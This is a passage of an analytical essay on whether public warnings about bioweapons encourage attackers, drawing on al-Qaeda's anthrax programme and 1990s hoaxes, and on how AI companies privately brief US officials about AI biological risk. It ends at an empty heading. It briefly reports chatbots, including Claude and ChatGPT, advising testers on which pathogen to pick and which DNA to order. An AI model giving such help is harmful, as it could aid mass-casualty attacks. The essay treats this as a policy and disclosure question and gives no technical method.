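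Al-Zawahiri turned to a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, for anthrax. Ahmed wrote from Europe in 1999 to complain about money, and later reported that he had failed to obtain a disease-causing strain. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His replacement was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, who spent several months of 2001 at a laboratory near Kandahar. The American-led invasion that October forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. Sufaat then asked a microbiologist in Indonesia to help restart the work, but the man refused. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December.

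Writers disagree about what he had achieved by then. Leitenberg obtained declassified copies of Ahmed's letters and concluded that al-Qaeda apparently never acquired a dangerous culture or got as far as laboratory work. In March 2005, however, a presidential commission on intelligence found the programme more advanced than analysts had believed. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated an unnamed "Agent X", though it had doubts about their reliability. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them.

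Leitenberg's reading is better supported, because al-Qaeda's scientist, Ahmed, admits in the letters that he failed. But Ahmed had left before Sufaat arrived, so the letters can't rule out progress in 2001.

The April 1999 message is not evidence of capability. Al-Zawahiri urged Atef to look for a specialist, which suggests that they didn't have one. The claim that had caught his attention, that such weapons were simple to make, turned out to be false for al-Qaeda, though the group was right to conclude from the warnings that its enemies were afraid. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so this mix of true and false fits it awkwardly, even though it is the most famous example of an attention hazard. The exaggeration arguably did some good by luring the group into two years of failure, but relying on that effect would be reckless, since al-Qaeda could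 have kept trying if not for the invasion.

### Leitenberg's charge and Wright's history

Leitenberg blames American officials and experts for much of the terrorist interest in biological weapons. He argues that between 1995 and 2000 they counted hoaxes as biological incidents, credited terrorists with the abilities of states and kept repeating that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. He calls this exaggeration "almost certainly the single greatest factor in provoking interest" among terrorist groups, and adds that ten years of public discussion had given them at least general suggestions about which paths to follow. He acknowledges the defence that governments won't pay for preparation without exaggeration.

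His evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. It consists largely of al-Zawahiri's message, which concerns one group. He calls exaggeration the greatest factor without weighing it against the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the stalled nuclear programme or whatever else al-Qaeda's leaders were reading.

He has better evidence that the warnings can also do harm by misleading defenders. The World Trade Center's director in 2001 recalled that security advisers had described chemical and biological attack as the coming threat. He bought protective suits and training for his security staff, and then al-Qaeda attacked the building with airliners.

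In *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006), the historian of science Susan Wright explains where the warnings came from, using government documents, press coverage and interviews with nine participants in the events. She found that few people in Washington connected terrorists with biological weapons at the end of the Cold War. By the end of Bill Clinton's presidency the connection was widely accepted, despite informed dissent inside and outside his administration. She quotes versions of "not if, but when" from a veteran of the old American weapons programme in July 1995, from Senate staff in March 1996 and, in February 1998, from Michael Osterholm, who later opposed publishing the bird-flu paper.

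There were far fewer recorded attacks than such language implied. Wright cites a study of 269 claimed uses of biological agents worldwide in the twentieth century. It found 27 substantiated cases in which a terrorist group had even shown an interest in them. In five of those cases the group used or tried to use an agent, and only one was known to have harmed anybody.

Wright's history confirms that public warnings were common before 1999 and that many went beyond the evidence. Al-Zawahiri could have heard the same message from dozens of people, which makes it harder to blame any single speech. But Wright writes about how Washington came to believe in the threat, and she doesn't try to trace how terrorists interpreted the warnings.

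### The bag of sugar and the anthrax hoaxes

People who blame a single speech usually point to one by William Cohen, Clinton's defence secretary. On 16 November 1997 he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on ABC television and said the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Leitenberg thinks the prediction was greatly exaggerated and believes it was the warning al-Zawahiri had in mind.

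The evidence for that link is weak. Leitenberg cites a personal communication and his own earlier book. Pita and Gunaratna call the link only a possibility, though they repeat his report that a photograph of Cohen with the bag was found in Afghanistan. If the photograph is real, somebody there noticed the broadcast, but nobody has said when. Al-Zawahiri wrote his message 17 months after the broadcast. Leitenberg also gives two starting dates for al-Qaeda's biological work, 1997–98 and 1999. If the earlier date is right, the work could have begun before Cohen spoke.

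Anthrax hoaxes allow a better test, because there were many of them and the authorities recorded when they happened. Leitenberg attributes them to official and media hype since 1996. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (1999), from the Monterey Institute of International Studies, gives the FBI's yearly caseload for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials combined. *Anthrax! Scary, Costly, Real* (1999) gives an FBI count for anthrax alone in late 1998. Reason (2001) uses figures from a Monterey database for the next two years. Live Science's *American Anthrax Terrorists Return* covers the weeks after someone mailed real anthrax in the autumn of 2001.

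| Period | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical year before the late 1990s | About 12 | FBI investigations, all four kinds of material | *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* |
| 1997 | 74 | The same | *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* |
| 1998 | 181 | The same | *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* |
| October to December 1998 | More than 20 | Anthrax threats examined by the FBI | *Anthrax! Scary, Costly, Real* |
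| 1999 | 91 | US anthrax threats, all hoaxes | Reason |
| 2000 | 34 | The same | Reason |
| Mid-October to 2 November 2001 | More than 8,600 | Anthrax hoaxes reported to postal inspectors | Live Science |

These counts measure different things, so only the large changes are meaningful. Most of the first big rise came before Cohen's broadcast, which aired with 45 days left in 1997. Even if the FBI had opened cases at the full 1998 rate from that day on, they would account for only about 22 of 1997's 74 investigations. That leaves about 52 from before the broadcast, more than four times the usual yearly total.

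One of the best-known hoaxes also came earlier, in April 1997, when someone sent a package labelled as anthrax to the Washington headquarters of B'nai B'rith, a Jewish organisation. It contained no anthrax, but Reason reports that the response cost more than $2 million and closed a major street for ten hours.

The best-documented cluster of anthrax letters came almost a year after the broadcast. On 30 October 1998 health clinics in Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee received letters that supposedly contained anthrax, and a run of threats in California followed in December, according to CDC's *Bioterrorism Alleging Use of Anthrax and Interim Guidelines for Management*. By then there had been other prompts, including the much-publicised arrest in February 1998 of a microbiologist who turned out to have only a harmless vaccine strain. Cohen didn't start the wave of hoaxes, though he may have encouraged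 the later ones.

The broader claim that warnings in general came before the wave is true. Patrick and the Senate staff had spoken by early 1996, before the jump in cases. The Tokyo attack also came before the jump, and *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* dates the increase from that attack. News reports of one hoax may also have inspired the next. The yearly totals can't separate these possible causes.

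Later figures fit the warning theory less well. Anthrax threats in the Monterey database fell by almost two-thirds between 1999 and 2000, even though the government ran at least two exercises in 2000 based on imaginary plague attacks. Threats surged in 2001, after a real attack. If publicity inspires imitators, publicity about a real attack seems to inspire far more than a warning does.

Even a perfect correlation between warnings and hoaxes would be weak evidence that warnings lead people to make weapons. A hoaxer exploits other people's fear and needs no biological skill. There were hundreds of anthrax hoaxes in the few years before October 2001, and none of the hoaxers is known to have had any anthrax. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that the letters sent that autumn were the first to carry virulent anthrax through the mail.

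### Why the effect may be small

Several attackers did not get the idea from US government warnings. The Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, deliberately made people ill with bacteria in 1984, and Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons without success from 1990 to 1994. Both efforts came before the wave of warnings that Wright describes. The FBI eventually attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked on anthrax for years at an army biodefence laboratory. If the FBI was right, the attacker learned about anthrax from his job.

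Al-Zawahiri probably learned more from the published book he was reading than from any official. He found further references in it and passed them to Atef. Governments could hardly have withdrawn the whole literature on these weapons, and once he was curious, he would have kept reading even if US officials had said nothing.

The surviving documents are also a poor sample. Hostile groups that heard the warnings and ignored them would have had no reason to write that down, even if they were the great majority. Al-Zawahiri's message is famous because it describes an effect of the warnings. Other groups may also have reacted to them, but their records may never have been found, whereas a journalist happened to buy the computer that held al-Zawahiri's message.

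Al-Qaeda, at least, already has the idea. Harmouch describes books by senior figures, published in 2022 and 2023, that urge followers to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and a June 2025 statement that promises an attack larger than 11 September. The group has also commented on how badly COVID-19 disrupted powerful countries. Everyone lived through that pandemic, so it made the effects of disease more widely known than Cohen could have.

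Warnings can also lead to better defences. Harmouch credits constant pressure from American intelligence agencies with preventing an al-Qaeda attack of this kind after 2001, and she fears that attention has since shifted elsewhere. If she is right, a country that stops talking about the threat may also stop looking for it. Within about four years of the 2001 attacks, the US government had committed almost $30 billion to biodefence, but the foreword to Leitenberg's study complains that it did so with virtually no analysis of the threat. That money followed real attacks, so it is weak evidence that warnings alone produce defences, and spending does not by itself show that anyone is safer.

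Neither Leitenberg nor Wright directly measured whether warnings give attackers the idea, though a measurement would settle more than these arguments can. A researcher would need to date the warnings, estimate how many people each one reached, and compare plots before and after, preferably using groups in countries where the warnings got little coverage as a comparison. But five real cases of use or attempted use in a century are too few for a statistical comparison. Hoaxes are common enough to study, but they reveal little about who could make a weapon.

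Any answer has to be a judgement from a few cases. Public warnings probably increased al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons, since its second-in-command wrote that they had. It is much more doubtful that they brought the group any closer to having one.

### What this means for warnings about AI

Like the warnings al-Zawahiri described, a warning that chatbots can help someone make a biological weapon is general and suggests that something difficult has become easier. The historical evidence applies to it fairly well, and implies that some hostile reader may take an interest.

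One more warning of this kind probably adds little. Amodei told Congress about the danger in 2023, newspapers have repeated it many times, and Harmouch makes the same point about language models in an article mainly about al-Qaeda. But al-Zawahiri wrote that the enemy had expressed its concern "repeatedly". If repetition makes the impression, every speaker contributes a little, even though each can truthfully say that the idea was already public.

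Al-Qaeda's failure is also less comforting if the new warnings are correct. Its leaders had the interest but lacked a capable specialist, and the fear about AI is that a model could partly fill that gap. The added risk from a warning is roughly

*extra attempts the warning causes × chance that an attempt succeeds*

Suppose a speech has a 1 in 100 chance of prompting one extra attempt, and such an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The speech then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. If AI made success five times as likely, the same speech would add 1 in 20,000. These numbers are invented, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives no reason to think that models from mid-2025 had anything like a fivefold effect. Still, the more accurate a general warning about AI is, the more hazardous it becomes, because any attempt it prompts is more likely to succeed. It also becomes more useful, because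 governments have more to prevent. This calculation covers only attempts that the warning causes, since a group that was going to try anyway would benefit from the model with or without the speech.

The historical record is much less useful for judging warnings that name a model, a weakness in its safeguards or a route to a weapon. Cohen named anthrax and al-Qaeda pursued it, but Aum Shinrikyo had already tried it, and it was an obvious choice for anyone who had read about the old state programmes. Al-Zawahiri's message and the hoaxes cannot show how attackers respond when an expert identifies an unfamiliar weakness.

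The case for withholding such specifics therefore rests on Bostrom's argument that a warning shortens an attacker's search, which applies most strongly when the warning names the model and the subject. A route or a way past the safeguards may also be a data hazard. The newspapers that published alarming chatbot conversations in 2026 left out such specifics, and they could justify doing so without proof from al-Qaeda's files.

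Naming a model that has a weakness helps attackers most before the developer fixes it, and may barely help them afterwards. A method that works with any capable model could stay dangerous for years. A tester who finds a fixable weakness therefore has good reason to tell the developer first and name the model publicly later.

For general warnings, the wording probably matters more than the decision to speak. Al-Zawahiri remembered the claim that these weapons were simple to make. A scientist who tells the public that AI may be raising the risk, and that governments should test for it, can add that most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed and that Aum Shinrikyo failed despite ample money. Those facts make the warning more accurate and give a would-be attacker less reason to think the work is easy.

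## Closed-door meetings, classified sessions and confidential reports

A scientist or company that keeps the specifics out of public warnings can still give them to officials in private. In the United States, the options are a closed-door meeting, a classified session or a legally required confidential report. The known company briefings on biology since 2023 appear to have been closed-door meetings, which have the fewest rules.

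### How a closed-door meeting works

A company can request a closed-door meeting by writing to a senator's office, or a committee can invite the company to one. The host decides who attends, and nobody needs a security clearance, so academics and junior aides can sit in. The briefer may show anything she lawfully holds, including a full transcript, and she decides what to leave out.

If a federal agency keeps the slides from a briefing, they become agency records, and anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency may withhold confidential commercial information, but the company has to trust it to do so. The act doesn't cover Congress, so slides left with a congressional office can't be requested under it. A cautious briefer can show the slides on her own laptop and leave no copy, but then the official has nothing to reread when a colleague asks exactly what the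 company claimed.

Executive branch officials commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, but a member of Congress who describes a closed-door meeting to a reporter usually breaks only a promise of confidentiality. In March 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark met members of the House Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors. Newsmax, relaying an Axios report, soon listed what they had discussed, including Anthropic's court fight with the Pentagon and how others can copy advanced AI systems (Thomas, 2026).

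Some meetings that sound private are publicly reported in detail. In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min, names eight of the lawmakers and reports what each said. Before sharing confidential material, a briefer therefore has to settle what listeners may disclose, including whether they may say that the meeting took place.

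### What Amodei told senators in 2023

Dario Amodei testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help people misuse biology. He described the results only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a fuller private briefing to any senator who wanted one.

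Amodei began the public version by saying that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of that knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued in a straight line, he said, there was a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards. The senators received this conclusion and forecast but did not learn how many experts took part, what they asked the models to do, or how they scored the answers.

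Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had recently briefed US government officials and people at private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". This is thin evidence because Anthropic chose the audience, Amodei gave neither names nor a number, and even a weak result can disquiet listeners if it is presented well. However, the witnesses testified under oath, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), and Amodei repeated the remark aloud. Any official who was unimpressed could have contradicted him.

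Five senators attended. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened by saying that he wanted the hearing to lead to enforceable laws. His first question was about threats to the 2024 election. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, first asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Both questions were fair, and Hawley's bore on the witness's motives. But a senator who had heard the biology results only in general terms had little in them to question.

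The forecast has the same weakness. The period Amodei named ended in July 2026. By then, Anthropic was treating its newest models as able to help with known biological weapons, but not with new ones. Readers can't tell from his testimony whether that amounts to "all the missing pieces", because he never said in public what the pieces were. An official who took the private briefing could have asked for a list of them, or at least for a test that would show if the forecast was wrong.

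### OpenAI's briefings in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's first large briefing on biology came two years later. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as "High" in biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. It also briefed the Trump administration and brought more than 50 government experts to its San Francisco headquarters, where they discussed how its systems could help with biological defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a reprint of a Washington Post article from August 2026.

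Presenting conclusions to a room of 50 people is safer than showing them transcripts. If each guest independently had a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. The public accounts do not describe what OpenAI showed its guests, so it is unclear whether the company kept to the upper layers of detail.

OpenAI gave more briefings in 2026. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reported in May that the company had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on its plan to open GPT-Rosalind, its restricted biology model, to government teams. OpenAI provided this information "on background", meaning that it was not attributed to a named person. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer described a recent series of briefings on biological risks for the White House and half a dozen agencies. Its source was one person, who asked for anonymity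 because the meetings were private. The two reports may describe some of the same meetings.

So outsiders know roughly who listened to OpenAI but not what they heard or whether it changed their minds.

### Classified sessions

In Congress, a party leader or committee chair usually asks for a classified session, and the executive branch decides whom to send and what they may show. Schumer (2023), then the Senate majority leader, wrote to colleagues on 9 July 2023 to announce the first classified briefing for all senators on AI and national security. It took place two days later in a room at the Capitol built to prevent eavesdropping. Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* lists Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, among the speakers. About 70 senators came, according to Defense Daily's *Classified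 AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*.

Schumer wrote that the classified session would cover how the United States was using AI for its security and what its adversaries were doing with it. His letter did not mention biology, and Reuters named no company among the speakers. Two weeks later, Amodei told senators more about AI bioweapon risk in a public hearing than the classified session is known to have covered.

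Members of Congress can attend classified sessions without a background investigation because their office entitles them to hear secrets. Their aides need a clearance and a reason to be there. A senator's health aide may have to wait outside, even if that aide is the only person in the office with a biology degree. Anyone who takes notes has to leave them in a secure room, so senators have to rely on memory afterward.

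An aide or official who repeats classified information can lose their clearance and be prosecuted. Members of Congress have more protection because the Constitution bars prosecuting them for what they say in official proceedings. This is why Senator Mike Gravel could read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. The Senate can still punish members who reveal its confidential business, and can even expel them.

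AI companies have also taken part in classified sessions, though the known ones were about hacking. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models and the implications for cybersecurity, A News reported, citing Axios. These sessions are only a limited guide to briefings on biology. An agency can check many claims about a software flaw by trying the attack on a test machine, and repairing the flaw reduces the danger. Checking a claim that a model could help a novice grow a virus may take months of laboratory work, and there may be no flaw to repair.

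A request for a classified briefing doesn't guarantee that one will be held. In September 2026 Schumer, by then Senate minority leader, requested another classified briefing for all senators, this time on how the administration tests powerful models, keeps technology from China and prepares for AI-enabled cyberattacks. His announcement gave no date or speakers, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).

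### When a company's findings can be secret by law

A company cannot make its own results classified, however dangerous they are. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the main US rules. An authorised official may classify information only under these conditions:

- The government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it by or for the government.
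- It falls into a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction or scientific matters that relate to national security.
- Its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can describe the damage.

A transcript of sound advice on making a biological weapon would fit the categories of information that can be classified, and an official could easily describe the damage from disclosing it. An official can classify the results if an agency pays for the test under a contract or government scientists run it, but not if Anthropic tests its own model with its own money and staff, because the government doesn't own those results.

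The rules are less clear when a company hands its slides to an agency. The agency can classify its own analysis of them. But the order defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access to information, and holding a copy probably doesn't give the agency that authority over the company's original. The company could then publish the same findings that the agency keeps secret. For the same reason, a classified session can include unclassified company results if officials bring classified information of their own, such as intelligence about who might misuse a model.

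The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition. Developers have reason to avoid classification too, because only cleared employees could keep working with the material, and a safety team that includes foreign nationals might lose access to its own finding.

The rule is different for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to decide to classify it. The US government has long maintained that this covers work by private people who never saw a government document. In 1979 it obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case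 after a newspaper published similar material, so the courts never finally settled whether the rule is constitutional.

As the government reads the law, a chatbot that worked out part of a warhead design could produce secret data as it wrote. The United States has no law that makes biological knowledge secret from the moment it is created, although federal rules restrict who may possess certain pathogens. Equally dangerous chatbot advice about a virus would therefore be an ordinary company document. Unless the government ran or paid for the test, the secrecy of a biological finding depends largely on contracts, company policy and the judgement of the people who hold it.

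One argument for leaving it that way is that biologists share most of their methods with medicine, so a born-secret rule broad enough to cover a dangerous transcript might also cover vaccine research. The bird-flu dispute of 2011–12 also showed that classification works badly for research already done in open laboratories. The drawback is that an official who receives a company's evidence can't assume that the law will protect it or stop the company from giving it to someone else.

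### Reports that the law requires

Companies choose whether to hold closed-door meetings, but since 2025 lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have added duties to report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are statutes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

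| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What government receives in confidence | What developers may leave out in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company; reports of critical safety incidents | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; the EU's powers to enforce the underlying duties date from August 2026 | The safety framework, a report on each model with samples of test results, and reports of serious incidents | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
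| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 and later amended; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours | Broadly the same as in California |

These rules apply mainly to the largest developers. The important difference between them is how much detail the government gets to see. Suppose a company's testers get a chatbot to write the kind of plan that alarmed David Relman, and the company then releases the model with new safeguards.

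In California, the company has to publish a summary of how it assessed catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It can leave out the transcript, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. It doesn't have to send that text to the state. The company sends confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but these concern its internal use of its models. The testers' discovery also wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, since that term mostly covers actual harm, stolen models and loss of control. The state could therefore learn little more about what the chatbot can do in biology than the public can learn from the company's website.

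Under the EU code, the company has to give the European Commission's AI Office a report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report explains how the company ran its tests and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with any others that materially shaped its view of the risk. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it to. Officials in Brussels could therefore receive the transcripts themselves and check the company's conclusion against some of the raw evidence. They would also have to guard dangerous text from several competing companies, which only a trained biologist can interpret. The AI Act requires them to keep this text confidential, but hackers could still steal it.

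As amended, New York's law resembles California's, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. None of its duties had taken effect by December 2026, so there is no record yet of how it works.

The US federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement instead. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the testing framework by early August and kept it confidential. Neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center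 for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the administration to release the framework.

The reasons for redacting a transcript don't obviously apply to the government's testing framework. Parts of the framework could reveal which weaknesses the government looks for, and those parts might deserve protection. But an attacker would gain little from knowing the general standard a model has to meet or how many companies submitted models. Schumer requested a classified session partly to learn what the framework contained.

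### The White House biosecurity team

Every private channel depends on somebody in government who is allowed to see the evidence and able to judge it. By the end of Joe Biden's presidency in January 2025, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, who coordinated the federal agencies and gave senior officials scientific advice. After Donald Trump returned, cuts and reorganisations quickly shrank the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. Former officials gave this account to the Washington Post, in an article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

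Three of the people who filled in said the group included a junior fellow who had no security clearance, a part-time RAND employee, two CIA employees who knew little about biosecurity, and an Air Force doctor who had previously advised the White House's medical staff. The fellow could not have attended a classified session on AI and biology. The CIA employees presumably could have, but they would have struggled to judge a model's advice. If no one at a briefing can tell whether plausible advice is correct, the official who reports to the president can pass on little more than how confident the company sounded.

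Closed-door meetings leave few documents, so when officials leave their jobs, much of what they learned goes with them. Any political appointees among the officials Anthropic briefed in 2023 had probably left by early 2025. Their successors would have had to ask for the briefing again, and could do so only if somebody told them it had happened.

The administration also removed all the staff of the White House office for pandemic preparedness, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. Two of the former officials said the administration had closed the National Security Council's health security unit as well. Reorganisations broke up parts of the intelligence director's office and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who ran the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably"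 left the country less well prepared.

During these changes, the government fell behind on its policy for synthesis screening, in which companies selling made-to-order DNA check what customers order and who they are. Trump told officials to revise Biden's policy by August 2025, and a year later they still had not published a revision. One of the former officials said the White House had damaged its own ability to make any lasting policy.

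A White House official disputed the criticism. The official called Biden's screening policy inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people who had worked on it, and said the administration was strengthening it. The official also said the administration had been developing policy for over a year and that its commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". The official did not address the questions about staffing.

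That reply has some merit, because headcount is only a rough measure of competence and thirty people can write a poor policy. Most of the critics spoke anonymously, and some of them had probably worked on the policies that Trump discarded. The newspaper's article also includes evidence in the administration's favour. An unnamed person described the recent OpenAI briefings, and Politico had reported a new White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. But the White House did not deny the losses when it had the chance, and several former officials gave a specific account of who was left. Their account is enough to conclude that for part of 2025 and 2026 a company with a frightening result would have had trouble finding a cleared, qualified listener at the White House, though it might still have found one at an agency or a national laboratory.

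Companies notice this too. A briefer who finds no scientist among the officials she meets can simplify the evidence for them, or she can go to the agency that still has biologists and hope they have some influence. Both options are worse than what the channel is supposed to provide.

### What listeners can say afterwards

News of private meetings tends to become public. Reporters learned the topics of Clark's session, a committee aide described the classified sessions of April 2026, and an unnamed source disclosed OpenAI's briefings on biology. None of these accounts included a dangerous detail. That is mildly reassuring about officials' discretion, though journalists generally don't want to print such details. It also doesn't indicate whether anyone stole a transcript, since a spy would keep the theft secret.

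The opposite problem, which is at least as common, is that legislators who hear something important may be unable to use it. After the secret session of July 2023, Schumer called it a "candid, wake up call". Senator Marco Rubio said there had to be guardrails. Senator Mike Lee warned against both ignoring the risks and squelching the technology, as SiliconANGLE's *US senators sound slightly overwhelmed at first-ever classified briefing on artificial intelligence* (2023) reports. Any of them could have said this without attending. A senator who wanted a costly new rule would have had to argue for it in open debate, against colleagues and lobbyists, without the evidence that had persuaded her.

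Voters cannot judge the session itself either. In 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a classified briefing unrelated to AI. Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called it "dodge and punt", while another Republican, Jim Banks, said it "answered all my questions". Roger Wicker, the chairman, declined to discuss it, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Readers could not tell which senator was right.

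As a partial remedy, intelligence agencies sometimes add a "tear line" to a secret report and write a short version below it that readers may share more widely. A company could do the same before a closed-door meeting by agreeing on two or three sentences that officials may quote, with a number in them if possible. For example, "The model raised novices' success on a harmless stand-in task from 5% to 15%" would give a legislator a specific claim to defend while giving an attacker almost no help. Amodei's testimony came close to this, but his public version had no number.

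A tear line also makes the company accountable, because everyone can see who wrote the sentence if it later proves false. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for claims made only in private, and listeners tend to trust secret information more than they should.

### Companies that brief on a danger and sell the defence

OpenAI's briefings in 2026 covered both a danger and a product. In May the company launched Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that gives vetted developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind so they can build defences against disease. On the same day it opened the model to selected US government and allied teams. Buntz reports that OpenAI was already working to bring in public health agencies, and had a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department and systems running at three national laboratories.

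The following month, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested steps for governments, including paying for places to test such tools and modernising how agencies buy technology. It argues that defenders need advanced models before less responsible people can use similar ones for harm. Officials who take OpenAI's warning more seriously will also see a stronger case for accepting its offer.

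In its cyber work, OpenAI has combined government briefings with offers of access to a model. In April 2026 it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defence staff at an event in Washington. Agencies that wanted the model could apply through the same vetting process as commercial customers. OpenAI then began briefing America's closest intelligence allies to get them "vetted and signed up", according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

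None of this shows that OpenAI exaggerated. A model that knows enough biology to help an attacker can probably help a defender too, and a company that found the danger but offered officials nothing against it would also deserve criticism. OpenAI is also paying for some of the access, at least at first. But a seller gains from making its model sound powerful, and in a private meeting no competitor or sceptic is there to object. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers both a later version's usefulness to science and its biological risks.

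An agency can limit the problem by holding two meetings. Its scientists would first hear the risk evidence without the sales staff present and write down their own estimate of the danger. Another team would then compare the product with its rivals, including tools that don't use a language model. The agency would have a written estimate from before the offer, which a later official could check even after everyone in the first meeting had left.

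## Demonstrations with the dangerous part removed

A briefer can bring a demonstration to a private meeting with officials. Since 2023, biologists, campaigners and government researchers have shown people in Washington a box of DNA, an app on a laptop and chatbots that refuse no requests. Presenters usually hide or remove the part that would help an attacker. An official can ask what she saw, what the presenter withheld, what he wants her to conclude, and how much of that conclusion is untested.

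### The box of test tubes

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing of the White House. His firm had tested Claude for Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the box as slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, with a dozen test tubes inside. The tubes held synthetic (made-to-order) DNA, the unassembled ingredients of a pathogen that might have caused a pandemic, and the recipe had come from a chatbot.

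Casagrande left out the laboratory work. The DNA could not infect anybody until a skilled person assembled it and grew the pathogen, so he could safely bring it to a meeting. He wanted the officials to conclude that chatbots could help terrorists choose a biological agent and obtain the materials, and that AI would soon help design worse agents. According to Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), a podcast with the reporter Riley Griffin, the officials also heard that the chatbot had given advice on using the finished pathogen. They were most startled by how Casagrande had learned what to put in the tubes.

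Press accounts disagree about who did what. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic left Casagrande free to brief the government, and that he asked Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to buy the DNA for a pathogen that Claude had suggested. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a chemist's blog post, quotes that passage. The New York Times, in an article The Star reprinted, reported that Esvelt questioned ChatGPT himself and got accurate instructions, including which raw materials to buy. In that account, he then filled the tubes and packed the box, and a colleague took it to the meeting.

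Both men may have questioned a chatbot, and each reporter may have heard half of the story. The difference between the accounts still matters. Claude and ChatGPT come from different companies, so an official who wanted the weakness fixed would need to know which one to call. And if Esvelt asked the questions, he could tell a good answer from a bad one, which an untrained terrorist could not do. A dated copy of the conversation, held by somebody the officials trusted, would have settled both points.

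The tubes were weak evidence. DNA from a deadly virus looks like any other DNA, so the officials had to take the contents on trust unless a government laboratory sequenced them. The right DNA does contain the design of a virus, though, so the blogger Chemjobber went too far in writing that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. Chemjobber's stronger objection was that an attacker could probably get more useful information from university libraries than from a chatbot, which the box's contents could not settle either way. According to Bloomberg, Casagrande himself called the box a stunt.

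### Whether the box changed policy

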